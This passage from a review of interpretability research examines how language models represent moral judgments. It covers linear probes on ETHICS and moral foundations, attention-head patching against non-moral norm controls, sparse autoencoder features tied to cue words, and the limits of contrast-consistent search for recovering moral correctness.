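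They did change how models behave in text-based games, but with a different method. They trained small add-on matrices on general instruction-following data, rather than ETHICS, to push the model's activations towards or away from those it has when instructed to behave immorally. Over 30 games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores how immorally a player acts, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat scored 110.0 when pushed towards immorality, 100.2 when left alone and 93.5 when pushed away from it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the scores were 97.6, 96.6 and 92.4. Something in the activations therefore affects conduct that the benchmark counts as immoral, but the games did not test whether it is the direction found in ETHICS.

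### Separate probes for the five parts of ETHICS

If moral judgments all relied on one good-or-bad direction, a probe trained on one kind of moral question should work on the others. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) tested this in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, using six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They turned the items in all five parts of ETHICS into choices between two answers and trained a separate logistic regression probe for each part at every layer.

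In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on unseen items from the same part ranged from 84% for utilitarianism to 95% for virtue. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model encodes character traits more readily than consequences, but the makeup of the data may explain some of the gap. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) drew their own sample from ETHICS and found that 88% of its virtue items had the same label, so a classifier that ignored the text could have scored 88%. If Xu and colleagues' virtue items were similarly lopsided, 95% on virtue may be less impressive than 84% on utilitarianism, where they randomized which scenario came first.

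They then tested each probe on the other four parts, using the layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The deontology probe got 67% of virtue items right. The commonsense probe got 51% of justice items right, which is about chance, but its confidence remained high. On the worst transfers, the gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 40 percentage points. For example, a probe with 95% average confidence and 50% accuracy would have a gap of 45 points.

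The failed transfer does not establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the models do not reduce ethics to a single dimension of good and bad, because the parts of ETHICS differ in form as well as in subject. A commonsense item narrates an act, while a justice item gives a reason for treating someone differently. A probe that relied on phrasing typical of stories about wrongdoing would fail on justice items even if the model had one general direction for good and bad. A better way to look for such a direction would be to train one probe on all five parts and test it on a new kind of moral question.

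They also argue that the uneven transfer counts against surface cues, because a generic cue would transfer equally well everywhere. This doesn't rule out a cue found only in the sentences of one part, which would not transfer at all.

Xu and colleagues conclude from follow-up experiments that their probes partly reflect how the benchmark's items are written. When they reworded test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' outputs for the two versions were only weakly correlated. When they steered the model along the probes' directions, its preference between answer A and answer B shifted, but it did not give more correct answers.

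One further result links the probes to behavior. For each scenario, Xu and colleagues calculated how strongly the deontology and utilitarianism probes disagreed:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|.

Here p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities, and c_d and c_u are their confidences. Confidence is 0 when the probability is 0.5 and rises to 1 when the probability is 0 or 1. If the deontology probe gives 0.9 and the utilitarianism probe gives 0.1, both confidences are 0.8 and the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the utilitarianism probe gives 0.45 instead, its confidence is 0.1 and the conflict drops to 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045.

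Xu and colleagues had the models answer high-conflict and low-conflict scenarios ten times each. Answers varied more where the conflict was higher, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. They warn that hard scenarios could cause both the conflict and the variation in answers. The deontology probe learned which excuses and duties crowdworkers find reasonable, and the utilitarianism probe learned what they find pleasant, so the labels do not support describing the conflict as a clash between duty and consequences inside the model.

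### Probes for moral foundations

ETHICS takes its five headings from philosophy. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop, instead classifies the concerns behind people's intuitive moral judgments. It lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later, and pairs each with its violation, such as care with harm and loyalty with betrayal. Psychologists measure how much weight a person gives each of the original five with a 30-question inventory, which *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) also gave to language models. Because the theory describes what people care about rather than what they should care about, a probe that recovers the foundations has recovered something about human psychology, whether or not sanctity and obedience matter morally.

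In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of the six moral foundations. Each probe had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Each pair contained a sentence about the foundation and a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote candidate pairs from handwritten examples, and automatic checks filtered them. In OLMo-2 1B, every probe reached 100% accuracy at one or more layers. With only 16 test sentences per foundation, this result shows little more than that the distinction is easy to read from the activations.

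The study's main result is that the six directions are mostly distinct but partly aligned. The average cosine between them was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. A cosine is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. If the model had only a general detector of moral content, all six probes would find roughly the same direction and the cosines would be near 1, whereas they would be near 0 if it represented the foundations independently.

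Some of the similarity between the moral directions could be an artefact, since probes that contrast loaded sentences with bland ones might share a direction for "not bland". To check, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. They also reached 100% accuracy, but their average cosine was 0.013, so their directions were nearly at right angles. This result depended on matching the neutral sentences to each concept. When non-moral concepts shared one pool of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, higher than the moral probes' average.

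The method alone therefore does not explain the shared component. It might still reflect emotional charge, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more upsetting than their neutral partners. Reblitz-Richardson names this as the main remaining objection and did not run the control that would settle it, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched partners. The objection is serious because Lu and colleagues found one axis shared by evaluation and assent, and Liga and colleagues could shift moral, other normative and purely descriptive judgments alike by adding a single direction.

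Even if the component is specifically moral, it only separates moral sentences from neutral ones, because the labels record what a sentence is about and not whether the act in it is right or wrong.

The directions also depend on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson derived directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and validated for the same six foundations. The two care directions, one from each dataset, had a cosine of 0.19, and no foundation's pair exceeded 0.21. Within the original dataset, the directions for *different* foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method. Noise must explain some of this, as there were only five vignettes per foundation. Still, the source of the sentences seems to have mattered at least as much as the foundation they were about.

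A change of style also reduced the probes' classification accuracy. When probes trained on short statements were tested on narrative dilemmas, they classified only 61.3% of texts correctly in the 1B model and 54.0% in the 7B model. But they still scored the moral text of a pair above its neutral partner more than 90% of the time. Narratives shifted all the scores together, so the thresholds no longer worked even though the directions did. Classification accuracy alone would therefore understate how well the probes generalized.

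The dilemmas set one foundation against another. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, so care conflicts with authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to tell each kind of dilemma from neutral text and measured how much of each new direction came from the two foundations in conflict. On average, those two accounted for 11.8% of the direction, against 4.4% for pairs of foundations that the dilemma did not involve, and they contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson takes this balance to mean that the model represents the conflict and not a verdict on it. The experiment cannot show that a verdict is absent, because a probe can learn to tell dilemmas from neutral text without detecting one. Its direction would look much the same in a model that did represent a verdict.

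*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the foundations in activations and reports that they lie along separable linear axes. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), probes had to predict a ten-number profile of how people categorize each item morally, a much harder task than telling moral text from neutral text. Linear probes did best on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where they explained 26% of the variation in these profiles, and 34% for care and harm, the easiest foundation. Probes can therefore be nearly perfect at a coarse moral distinction even when they recover finer ones only weakly.

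### Probes that follow a model's reasoning

Huang and colleagues fitted their probes to activations from the model's own reasoning about a moral problem, whereas the studies above used text that the model had not written. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B worked through scenarios from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101 in four steps, from identifying the issue to a final judgment. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. A step might get 40 points for deontology, 30 for utilitarianism, 20 for virtue ethics and 10 for contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

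The probe predicted this mixture from the activation at the end of the step. Huang and colleagues scored it by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and assigned mixtures are equal and grows the more they differ. They report two baselines, one that gives every theory an equal share and one that gives the typical mixture for that step regardless of the scenario.

| Prediction | Divergence, Llama-3.3-70B | Divergence, Qwen2.5-72B |
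|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.199 | 0.189 |
| Typical mixture for the step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe at its best layer | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Probe trained on the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The Llama probe cuts the divergence by 38% compared with a baseline of equal shares. Knowing only which of the four steps the model has reached is enough to get more than half of that improvement, since models tend to turn to consequences at the third step, when the prompt asks them to consider several perspectives. The probes' advantage over the typical mixture is 22% for Llama and 17% for Qwen. These gains are modest, and neither baseline uses the words in the step. If the model has just written "she has a duty to tell him", a simple word counter could also predict a large share for deontology. Comparing the probe with such a counter, as Garg recommends, would show how much the activations add.

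The labels are also uncertain. Three human annotators' mixtures had an average cosine of 0.859 with those of GPT-OSS-120B, which Huang and colleagues call moderate agreement. Mixtures of five positive numbers tend to have high cosines with one another. If the scorer had divided its points 36, 25, 18, 13 and 8, a mixture giving 20 to each theory would have a cosine of 0.90 with it.

A probe trained on one model and applied to the other did worse than the typical mixture. The paper concludes that model-specific components dominate. The result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because separately trained models have no reason to store the same thing in the same coordinates, even if their representations are otherwise alike.

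Steering gave inconsistent results across the two models. Without steering, both were slightly more accurate on scenarios where they had kept to one theory throughout than on those where they had switched theories. Steering towards consistency widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but slightly reversed it in Llama, from 1.3 to −0.2. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which may explain part of either change.

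### What these correlations can show

The studies provide good evidence that a weighted sum of activations can predict much of what people say about right and wrong, and which moral concerns a text involves, in language models of many sizes from several developers. This is informative because a model could have encoded this information in a form that no linear probe can read.

None of the scores compares an approved answer with a correct one where the two differ. Schramowski and colleagues measured correlation with the share of people who say yes, so a direction that matched the views of a correct minority would lower the correlation. Freire, Zou, Xu and their respective colleagues measured accuracy against ETHICS labels, which record what workers agreed on. The foundation probes and the reasoning probes are not scored on verdicts, and a model can appeal to duty whether its conclusion is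 good or bad. Huang and colleagues report how often the models' final judgments were correct, but they count a judgment as correct if it matches the benchmark, and they say that they do not defend the benchmark's labels where a scenario is hard to settle with a single answer.

The closest thing to the missing comparison is an experiment on facts in *Representation Engineering*. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, so the answer many people would give is often false. LLaMA-2-Chat-70B was right 29.9% of the time when it chose the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. When Zou and colleagues chose answers with a truthfulness direction instead, accuracy was between 66% and 70%, depending on the examples they had used to find the direction. They had used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign, but the direction did favour facts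 over common errors. It may have favoured what well-informed people write, since reference works also print the correct answers. A moral version of the test would need a list of popular moral errors. Someone might have compiled one from disputed cases, but ETHICS leaves those out.

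## Controlled tests of moral content against other norms and cue words

Most probe studies compare approved acts with condemned ones, or moral text with neutral text. Neither comparison can show that a direction is specific to morality, because people also condemn rude remarks and foolish shortcuts, and neutral text lacks norms of every kind. A better control is text that calls for judging someone's conduct by a nonmoral standard. Psychologists have used such controls with people since the 1970s.

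### One system for norms or two

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators tested whether young children treat all rules alike. They described a child hitting another child, or a child wearing pajamas to school, and asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at another school or in another country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children gave systematically different answers to the two kinds of case by their fourth birthday. They said that hitting was wrong whatever the teacher allowed and wherever it happened, but that wearing pajamas only broke a local rule, which someone in charge could change. People also tend to rate moral transgressions as more serious than conventional ones. Turiel concluded that morality and convention are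 separate domains of thought, and he tied morality to harm, justice and rights.

Later studies produced answers that fit neither domain. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) describes a web survey in which 52% of respondents said it was OK three hundred years ago for a ship's officer to whip a sailor for being drunk on watch, and 6% said it was OK on a modern ship. In the same survey, 8% approved of a teacher spanking a disruptive boy if the law and the principal forbade spanking, and 48% approved if both allowed it. Whipping and spanking hurt someone, so on Turiel's account neither the period nor the rules should change people's answers. Conversely, people in other studies condemned acts that they called harmless, such as privately cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and said that no authority could make them acceptable. Defenders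 of Turiel dispute the methods of several of these studies, and the debate is still open.

The rival view is that people use one capacity for norms of every kind. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, propose that an innate mechanism picks up the norms of the surrounding group and motivates people to follow them and to punish those who don't. These norms can concern violence, dress or the disposal of the dead, and they can differ greatly between groups. The Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America allow people to settle conflicts with violence.

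A language model, too, might use separate components to evaluate thefts and table manners, or it might use the same ones for both.

### Matched pairs and copied heads

Liga and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A prompt ending in "is morally" combines a moral subject, a request for a verdict on someone's conduct, and a cue word. They wanted to know which of the three a model component responds to.

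To separate these, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, so that one is better by a particular standard.

| Standard | Words that differ | Rest of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | comforting / mocking | a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | inspecting / forgetting | the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | greeting / avoiding | the host when you arrive at a party |
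| Aesthetic | trimming / hacking | the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (reasoning and evidence) | verifying / trusting | a surprising statistic before citing it |

Another set pairs descriptions that differ in how good something is, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after severe drought, but contain no judgment of anyone's conduct.

Five annotators, who did not know what each pair was for, rated 242 pairs. A pair stayed in the set only if at least four annotators picked the intended better version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard (moral, some other norm, or none). This left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 involved another norm and 40 were descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the difference was, the annotators rated the moral pairs 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

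Each phrase appeared in two prompts that were identical except that one ended in "is morally" and the other in "is". The score for each prompt was the total probability that the model gave to 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus the total for 14 negative ones. The model's preference within a pair was the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one.

Liga and colleagues then measured the contribution of individual attention heads. Each layer's attention step consists of several heads, and Llama-3.2-1B has 512 in all. They used activation patching, which runs the model on "Mocking a crying child at the playground is" while replacing one head's output with the output it produced for the "comforting" version. The two versions have equal numbers of tokens, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other. If the replacement raises the score for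 mocking from −0.50 to −0.45, that head's effect on the pair is 0.05.

Effects can be larger on some pairs than on others for reasons that have nothing to do with a particular head, so Liga and colleagues converted them to shares:

share of head h on pair i = |effect of h on i| ÷ sum of |effects of all heads on i|.

Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.04 on a moral pair and 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02 on an etiquette pair. Each head's effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but the heads' shares of the total effect are 50%, 25% and 25% on both pairs, so none of the heads is specialised for morality.

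The main test used ten heads in each model that an earlier search, on 73 other moral pairs, had identified as moral. Liga and colleagues divided these heads' combined share on moral pairs by their combined share on pairs about other norms. If the heads responded to moral content, the ratio should be well above 1. If they responded to norms in general, it should be close to 1. If they responded only to the word "morally", they should matter little once the word was removed. The researchers recorded their hypotheses and how they would interpret each outcome before running any model on the new pairs.

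### A shared route to the verdict

Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it, so the supposedly moral heads contributed about as much when the model judged a guest who avoids the host as when it judged someone who mocks a crying child. The heads also responded to more than the cue word, since without it they still contributed four to five times as much as ten heads chosen at random.

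The ten heads also contribute on pairs that don't involve norms, so "evaluation" describes their role better than "norms" does. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, as when someone wins or loses a raffle. Without the cue word, the ten heads carried the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. On descriptive pairs about things, such as the harvest, their share was somewhat smaller but still four times that of random heads.

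Copying a head's output shows that the head can change the score. To test how much the score depends on the ten heads, Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, which removes whatever was specific to the phrase. With the cue word, this reduced the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. They repeated the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half labelled acceptable (training a dog to shake hands) and half unacceptable (smothering a crying baby). Replacing the ten heads' outputs reduced the difference in score between the two groups by a median of 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

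The ETHICS result matters for earlier probe studies because many of them also used ETHICS. In these models, a large part of the difference between the benchmark's acceptable and unacceptable scenarios passes through components that also respond to party manners and bad luck.

The moral and non-moral directions also overlap. Liga and colleagues computed one direction from moral pairs and another from pairs about other norms, each time averaging the difference in activations between the better and worse versions. The cosine between the two directions was 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model. The researchers shifted judgments of every kind with a single direction, computed from the non-moral norms alone. A probe trained only on examples about prudence, manners, taste and evidence could therefore come close to a moral probe.

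A shared pathway would also help explain why moral judgments influence unrelated ones. Cho and colleagues, who had found this influence in grammar ratings, also tested ratings of economic value. Their sentences mentioned an object of known price alongside a good or bad act, such as a watch worn by a nurse at a kidney donation. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the objects' value correlated at 0.73 with moral ratings and only 0.24 with retail prices. Reversing the moral component of the activations made the value ratings more accurate. Some closed models showed a weaker effect.

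The result about the heads has two limits. The ten heads account for only part of each verdict, and a specialised moral component could exist among the components the study did not examine. The test also reads verdicts from evaluative words. When models instead chose between the two versions of a pair by answering "A" or "B", removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on pairs about other norms.

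### Three ways to find a moral component that isn't there

Liga and colleagues identified three errors that had made the ten heads seem related to morality in the original search. Other studies could easily make the same errors.

One method is to compare raw effects. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads (86%) had a significantly larger effect on the original moral pairs than on the controls. But the average effect across all heads was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs, so nearly any head would have passed this test. The result therefore does not show that 86% of the heads are specialized for morality. Comparing shares instead removes this general difference.

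Another error is to put the controls in a different sentence frame. The original control prompts were about topics such as the weather in Paris, and ended in phrases like "is typically" instead of "is morally". In a pilot, Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms, using the same "is morally" frame and the same answer words for both. The average raw effect on the moral pairs was then only 1.03 times the effect on the other pairs. This rules out moral content as the explanation for the original difference, but the pilot can't show how much of that difference came from the frame and how much from the answer words or the descriptive subject matter.

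Testing components on the examples used to select them is also a mistake. Heads that score high on a particular set of moral pairs do so partly by chance, and partly because each head's contribution differs somewhat between any two sets of pairs. Testing on new pairs addresses chance. To address the other cause, Liga and colleagues ran the selection in both directions. With the cue word, heads chosen on half of the new moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the remaining moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. Heads chosen on half of the pairs about other norms had a share 1.01 times as large on the rest of those pairs as on moral pairs. The 4% advantage for moral pairs means little, since the reverse selection produces a 1% advantage for pairs about other norms.

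Probes are subject to these errors too. Separating moral statements from facts about the weather is a much easier test of a direction than separating them from advice about manners.

### Features that follow the word "morally"

Some researchers look for moral components with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. These vectors are called features, and researchers hope that each represents one recognisable thing. Liga and colleagues used 14 such sets, trained on seven of their models. In each set, they found between 37 and 222 features that separated the original moral prompts from neutral ones.

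Most of these features responded to the last word of the prompt. When prompts ended in "morally", descriptive phrases activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. For example, a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" activated them almost as strongly as one about mocking a child. Removing "morally" reduced their activation on moral phrases to between 1% and 33% of its original level. In most sets, replacing "morally" with "ethically" produced about four fifths of the original activation, "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" had little more effect than giving no cue.

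*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) observes the model's activity on 54 moral prompts and suggests a related hypothesis, that a prompt's surface vocabulary selects which family of features leads and the model then generates its answer within that frame. The study's design could not distinguish this from simple overlap in wording. The cue-word experiments support part of the hypothesis, since vocabulary strongly affects which features are active. But the ten heads contribute to the verdict with or without the word "morally", so a change in the active features need not mean a change in how the model reaches its verdict.

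The sparse autoencoders limit these findings. They reproduce each activation fairly well but capture little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, which is where a verdict would appear. A model could therefore represent moral content that the autoencoders' features miss.

### The models still know which standard applies

Although the models use a shared process to judge by different standards, they can distinguish those standards. Liga and colleagues gave each model five worked examples, then had it complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". The standard to which the model assigned the highest probability matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

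Topic could explain some of this success, because moral phrases often mention children and strangers. To control for this, the researchers wrote pairs of situations that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. They treated harm to the child as a moral matter and harm to oneself as a prudential one. A classifier trained on the activations from the main pairs identified the moral situation in 90% of these new pairs. The activations therefore contain information about the standard even when the scenario and nearly all the words are the same.

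This information has a small influence on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues estimated a direction for moral words such as "morality" and "ethics", then removed it from the activations at one layer or replaced it with the direction for another standard. The preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. For other pairs, it fell by less or not at all. Removing the ten shared heads had reduced the preference by about a fifth.

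The direction for "this is a moral matter" also differs from the direction for "this is good". When the researchers added the average difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms, all 14 models became more likely to call a matter moral. But they also evaluated every kind of pair less favourably, and moral pairs did not stand out.

### Moral foundations compared with social norms

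*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, by Chenxiao Yu and colleagues, also uses other norms as a control. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and, citing Turiel, added a category of social norms to the five original moral foundations. They expanded a set of short scenarios written by psychologists to about 200 per category. To get a direction for each foundation, they took the difference between the average activations for its scenarios and those for either the other foundations' scenarios or breaches of social norms.

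They tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven base models, which had only learned to predict text, every direction separated its foundation's posts from a social-norm baseline. The separations ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, which leaves a great deal of overlap. Further training as an assistant had mixed effects, increasing the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and shrinking all five separations in Qwen2.5-7B.

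Yu and colleagues then looked for sparse autoencoder features that pointed in the same direction as the contrast between a moral foundation and social norms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress.

A newer version of the psychologists' moral foundations inventory measured the effect of steering. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation and subtracting it lowered the score, both close to linearly. Steering with only the ten best-matching features worked better than steering with the full direction in 17 of 20 combinations. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology in ways that match known links between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

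These results are compatible with those of Liga and colleagues, because a model can have separate directions for care and authority and still use the same heads to decide whether an act is good or bad. Yu and colleagues also conclude that separable directions support theories in which morality has several basic concerns over theories that reduce it to harm. The evidence for this is weaker, because scenarios about suffering differ in topic from scenarios about disobedience, and a model would probably separate them whichever theory of human morality was true. The seatbelt comparison controls for topic much better, but it only contrasts morality with prudence.

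### Knowing the category is not knowing the answer

Finding a direction that separates morality from etiquette is not necessarily progress towards finding one that tracks moral correctness. The philosopher William Frankena pointed out that "moral" has two opposites. A judgment is moral as opposed to non-moral if it concerns morality rather than manners, taste or law, while an act or a judgment is moral as opposed to immoral if it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some psychologists in Turiel's tradition confuse the two senses, writing as though evidence that people treat a judgment as moral also established that it is true.

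A slaveholder in Charleston and an abolitionist in Boston could agree that when the Ohio woman hid a man escaping slavery in 1850, it was a moral matter, and that slurping soup was a matter of manners. They would still disagree about whether she did right. A model that reproduced the slaveholder's opinions exactly could sort every act into the correct category and use a separate direction for moral matters, yet still label her act wrong, because its labels would reflect what one group approved of in both categories.

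The matched pairs cannot show whether the 14 models do the same with present-day opinion. As with ETHICS, the filter for agreement makes approval and correctness very likely to coincide on nearly all of the pairs. This overlap was not a problem for the question Liga and colleagues asked, but it means that the ten heads would have the same shares whether they contributed to reporting common opinion or to judging what is right.

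In his questions about authority, Turiel asked whether an act would be wrong even if people allowed it. A researcher could adapt these questions by adding to each prompt that the school permits hitting, or permits pajamas. If a probe's score changed only for the pajamas, that would show that the probe does not simply follow the local rule. But it could still be tracking most people's opinions rather than moral correctness, because most people also say that hitting is wrong whatever the school permits.

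If such a probe matched the respondents in the survey about whipping, it would score the officer's action as wrong on the modern ship and near the midpoint between right and wrong on the ship three hundred years ago. A moral realist who thinks that whipping a drunken sailor was always wrong would count the second score as an error, while someone who thinks that right and wrong depend partly on the practices of the time could accept both scores.

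## Why consistency under negation does not fix what an unsupervised probe finds

A moral probe trained on crowdworkers' labels learns their opinions, including the mistaken ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, raise the same problem for factual statements. They point out that people can only label sentences whose truth they are sure of, which excludes debatable ones such as "We are morally responsible for our choices." A probe that does well on the labeled sentences may therefore have learned "true and commonly believed", "true and socially acceptable to assert" or "believed by most Westerners".

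Probes trained on labels can also contradict themselves. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B with affirmative statements, such as "The earth orbits the sun", and tested them on negated ones. Five of the six probes did worse than chance.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method uses no labels and penalises contradictions between a statement and its negation, which cannot both be true. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to have this structure. If they were right, searching for a direction with this structure could find truth without labels. Applied to moral questions, the search might find moral correctness without learning anyone's opinion.

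### Direct reporters and human simulators

CCS addresses a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally, whether or not its output reflects it. A probe that answers questions well from a model's activations may be a direct reporter, which gives the answer that the model's information supports, or a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person would give. The two differ only on questions that people get wrong.

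A moral probe that scores 95% on ETHICS could be a direct reporter, which tracks what is morally correct, or a simulator, which tracks what people would approve of. Training without labels removes one reason to expect a simulator, because it no longer rewards matching human answers. But for the probe to be a direct reporter, something else in the training must favour that result, and in Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) the only candidate is consistency under negation.

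### How CCS works

The researcher starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Was it right to hide the man who had escaped slavery?" Each question becomes a contrast pair, where x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The researcher runs both texts through the frozen model and records an activation for each.

The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe could be perfectly consistent but useless if it gave 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. To prevent this, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Ideally, the main remaining difference within a pair is that one answer is true and the other false.

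The probe turns each normalised activation into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average of this loss over all questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term, in square brackets, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the other part, the confidence term, requires at least one of the probabilities to be near 0. After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which counts as "Yes" if above 0.5.

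If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 and the confidence term is 0.1² = 0.01, so the loss is 0.01. If it gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the consistency term is (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0 and the loss is again 0.01. The loss is 0.25 if the probe gives 0.5 to both, and 1.45 if it gives 0.9 to both. The loss therefore penalises hedging and contradiction, but stays the same when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are swapped.

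Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets covering topics such as film reviews, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning, but not morality. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted for bias towards one option) and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels.

One experiment seemed to favour the direct reporter. When Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they found that a series of correct answers affected the models in much the same way. The added text may just have confused UnifiedQA, in which case the experiment does not show that CCS stays accurate when a prompt pushes the model towards false answers.

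### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Their first theorem is that, for any such property, some probe has the lowest possible loss and answers 1 to every question that has the property and 0 to every question that does not.

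The proof constructs the probe. Let p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then:

- consistency term: [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0
- confidence term: min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is 0
- answer: ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q)

Both terms are squares, so the loss cannot be below zero. The proof holds for any h, including the correct answer, the answer a bishop would give, or whether the question has an even number of letters.

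The second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe p with answers f(q), and any other set of answers g(q), there is a probe p′ that answers g(q) to every question q and has the same loss, L(p′) = L(p). This new probe keeps p's outputs on questions where f and g agree, and replaces each output p with 1 − p where they disagree.

This theorem needs a small correction to the confidence term, which originally rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues use min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}² instead. For example, if p gives 0.8 and 0.1, its reversal gives 0.2 and 0.9. The consistency term and the corrected confidence term are each 0.01 for both probes. With the original confidence term, the reversal's loss would be 0.03 higher. The second theorem means that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found one property rather than another, since every rival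 set of answers has a probe with the same loss.

For a moral example, suppose the woman in Ohio was right to hide the man. One probe tracks correctness, and the other tracks what respectable people in Charleston thought in 1850.

| Question | Correctness probe ("Yes", "No") | Charleston probe ("Yes", "No") | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it right to return the lost wallet? | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
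| Was it right to poison the neighbour's well? | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Was it right to hide the man who had escaped slavery? | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |

The probes give opposite answers to the last question, and CCS has no reason to prefer either.

Requiring consistency under negation rules out probes for some versions of approval. On a question that divides people evenly, neither answer is widely accepted, so a probe for "most people accept this" might give 0.1 to both "Yes" and "No" and incur a penalty of 0.65. But a dataset filtered for agreement contains hardly any such questions, and a probe for "more people accept this than its opposite" avoids the penalty except when opinion is exactly tied. If some moral questions have no correct answer, as some philosophers hold, a probe for correctness could incur the same penalty on those questions.

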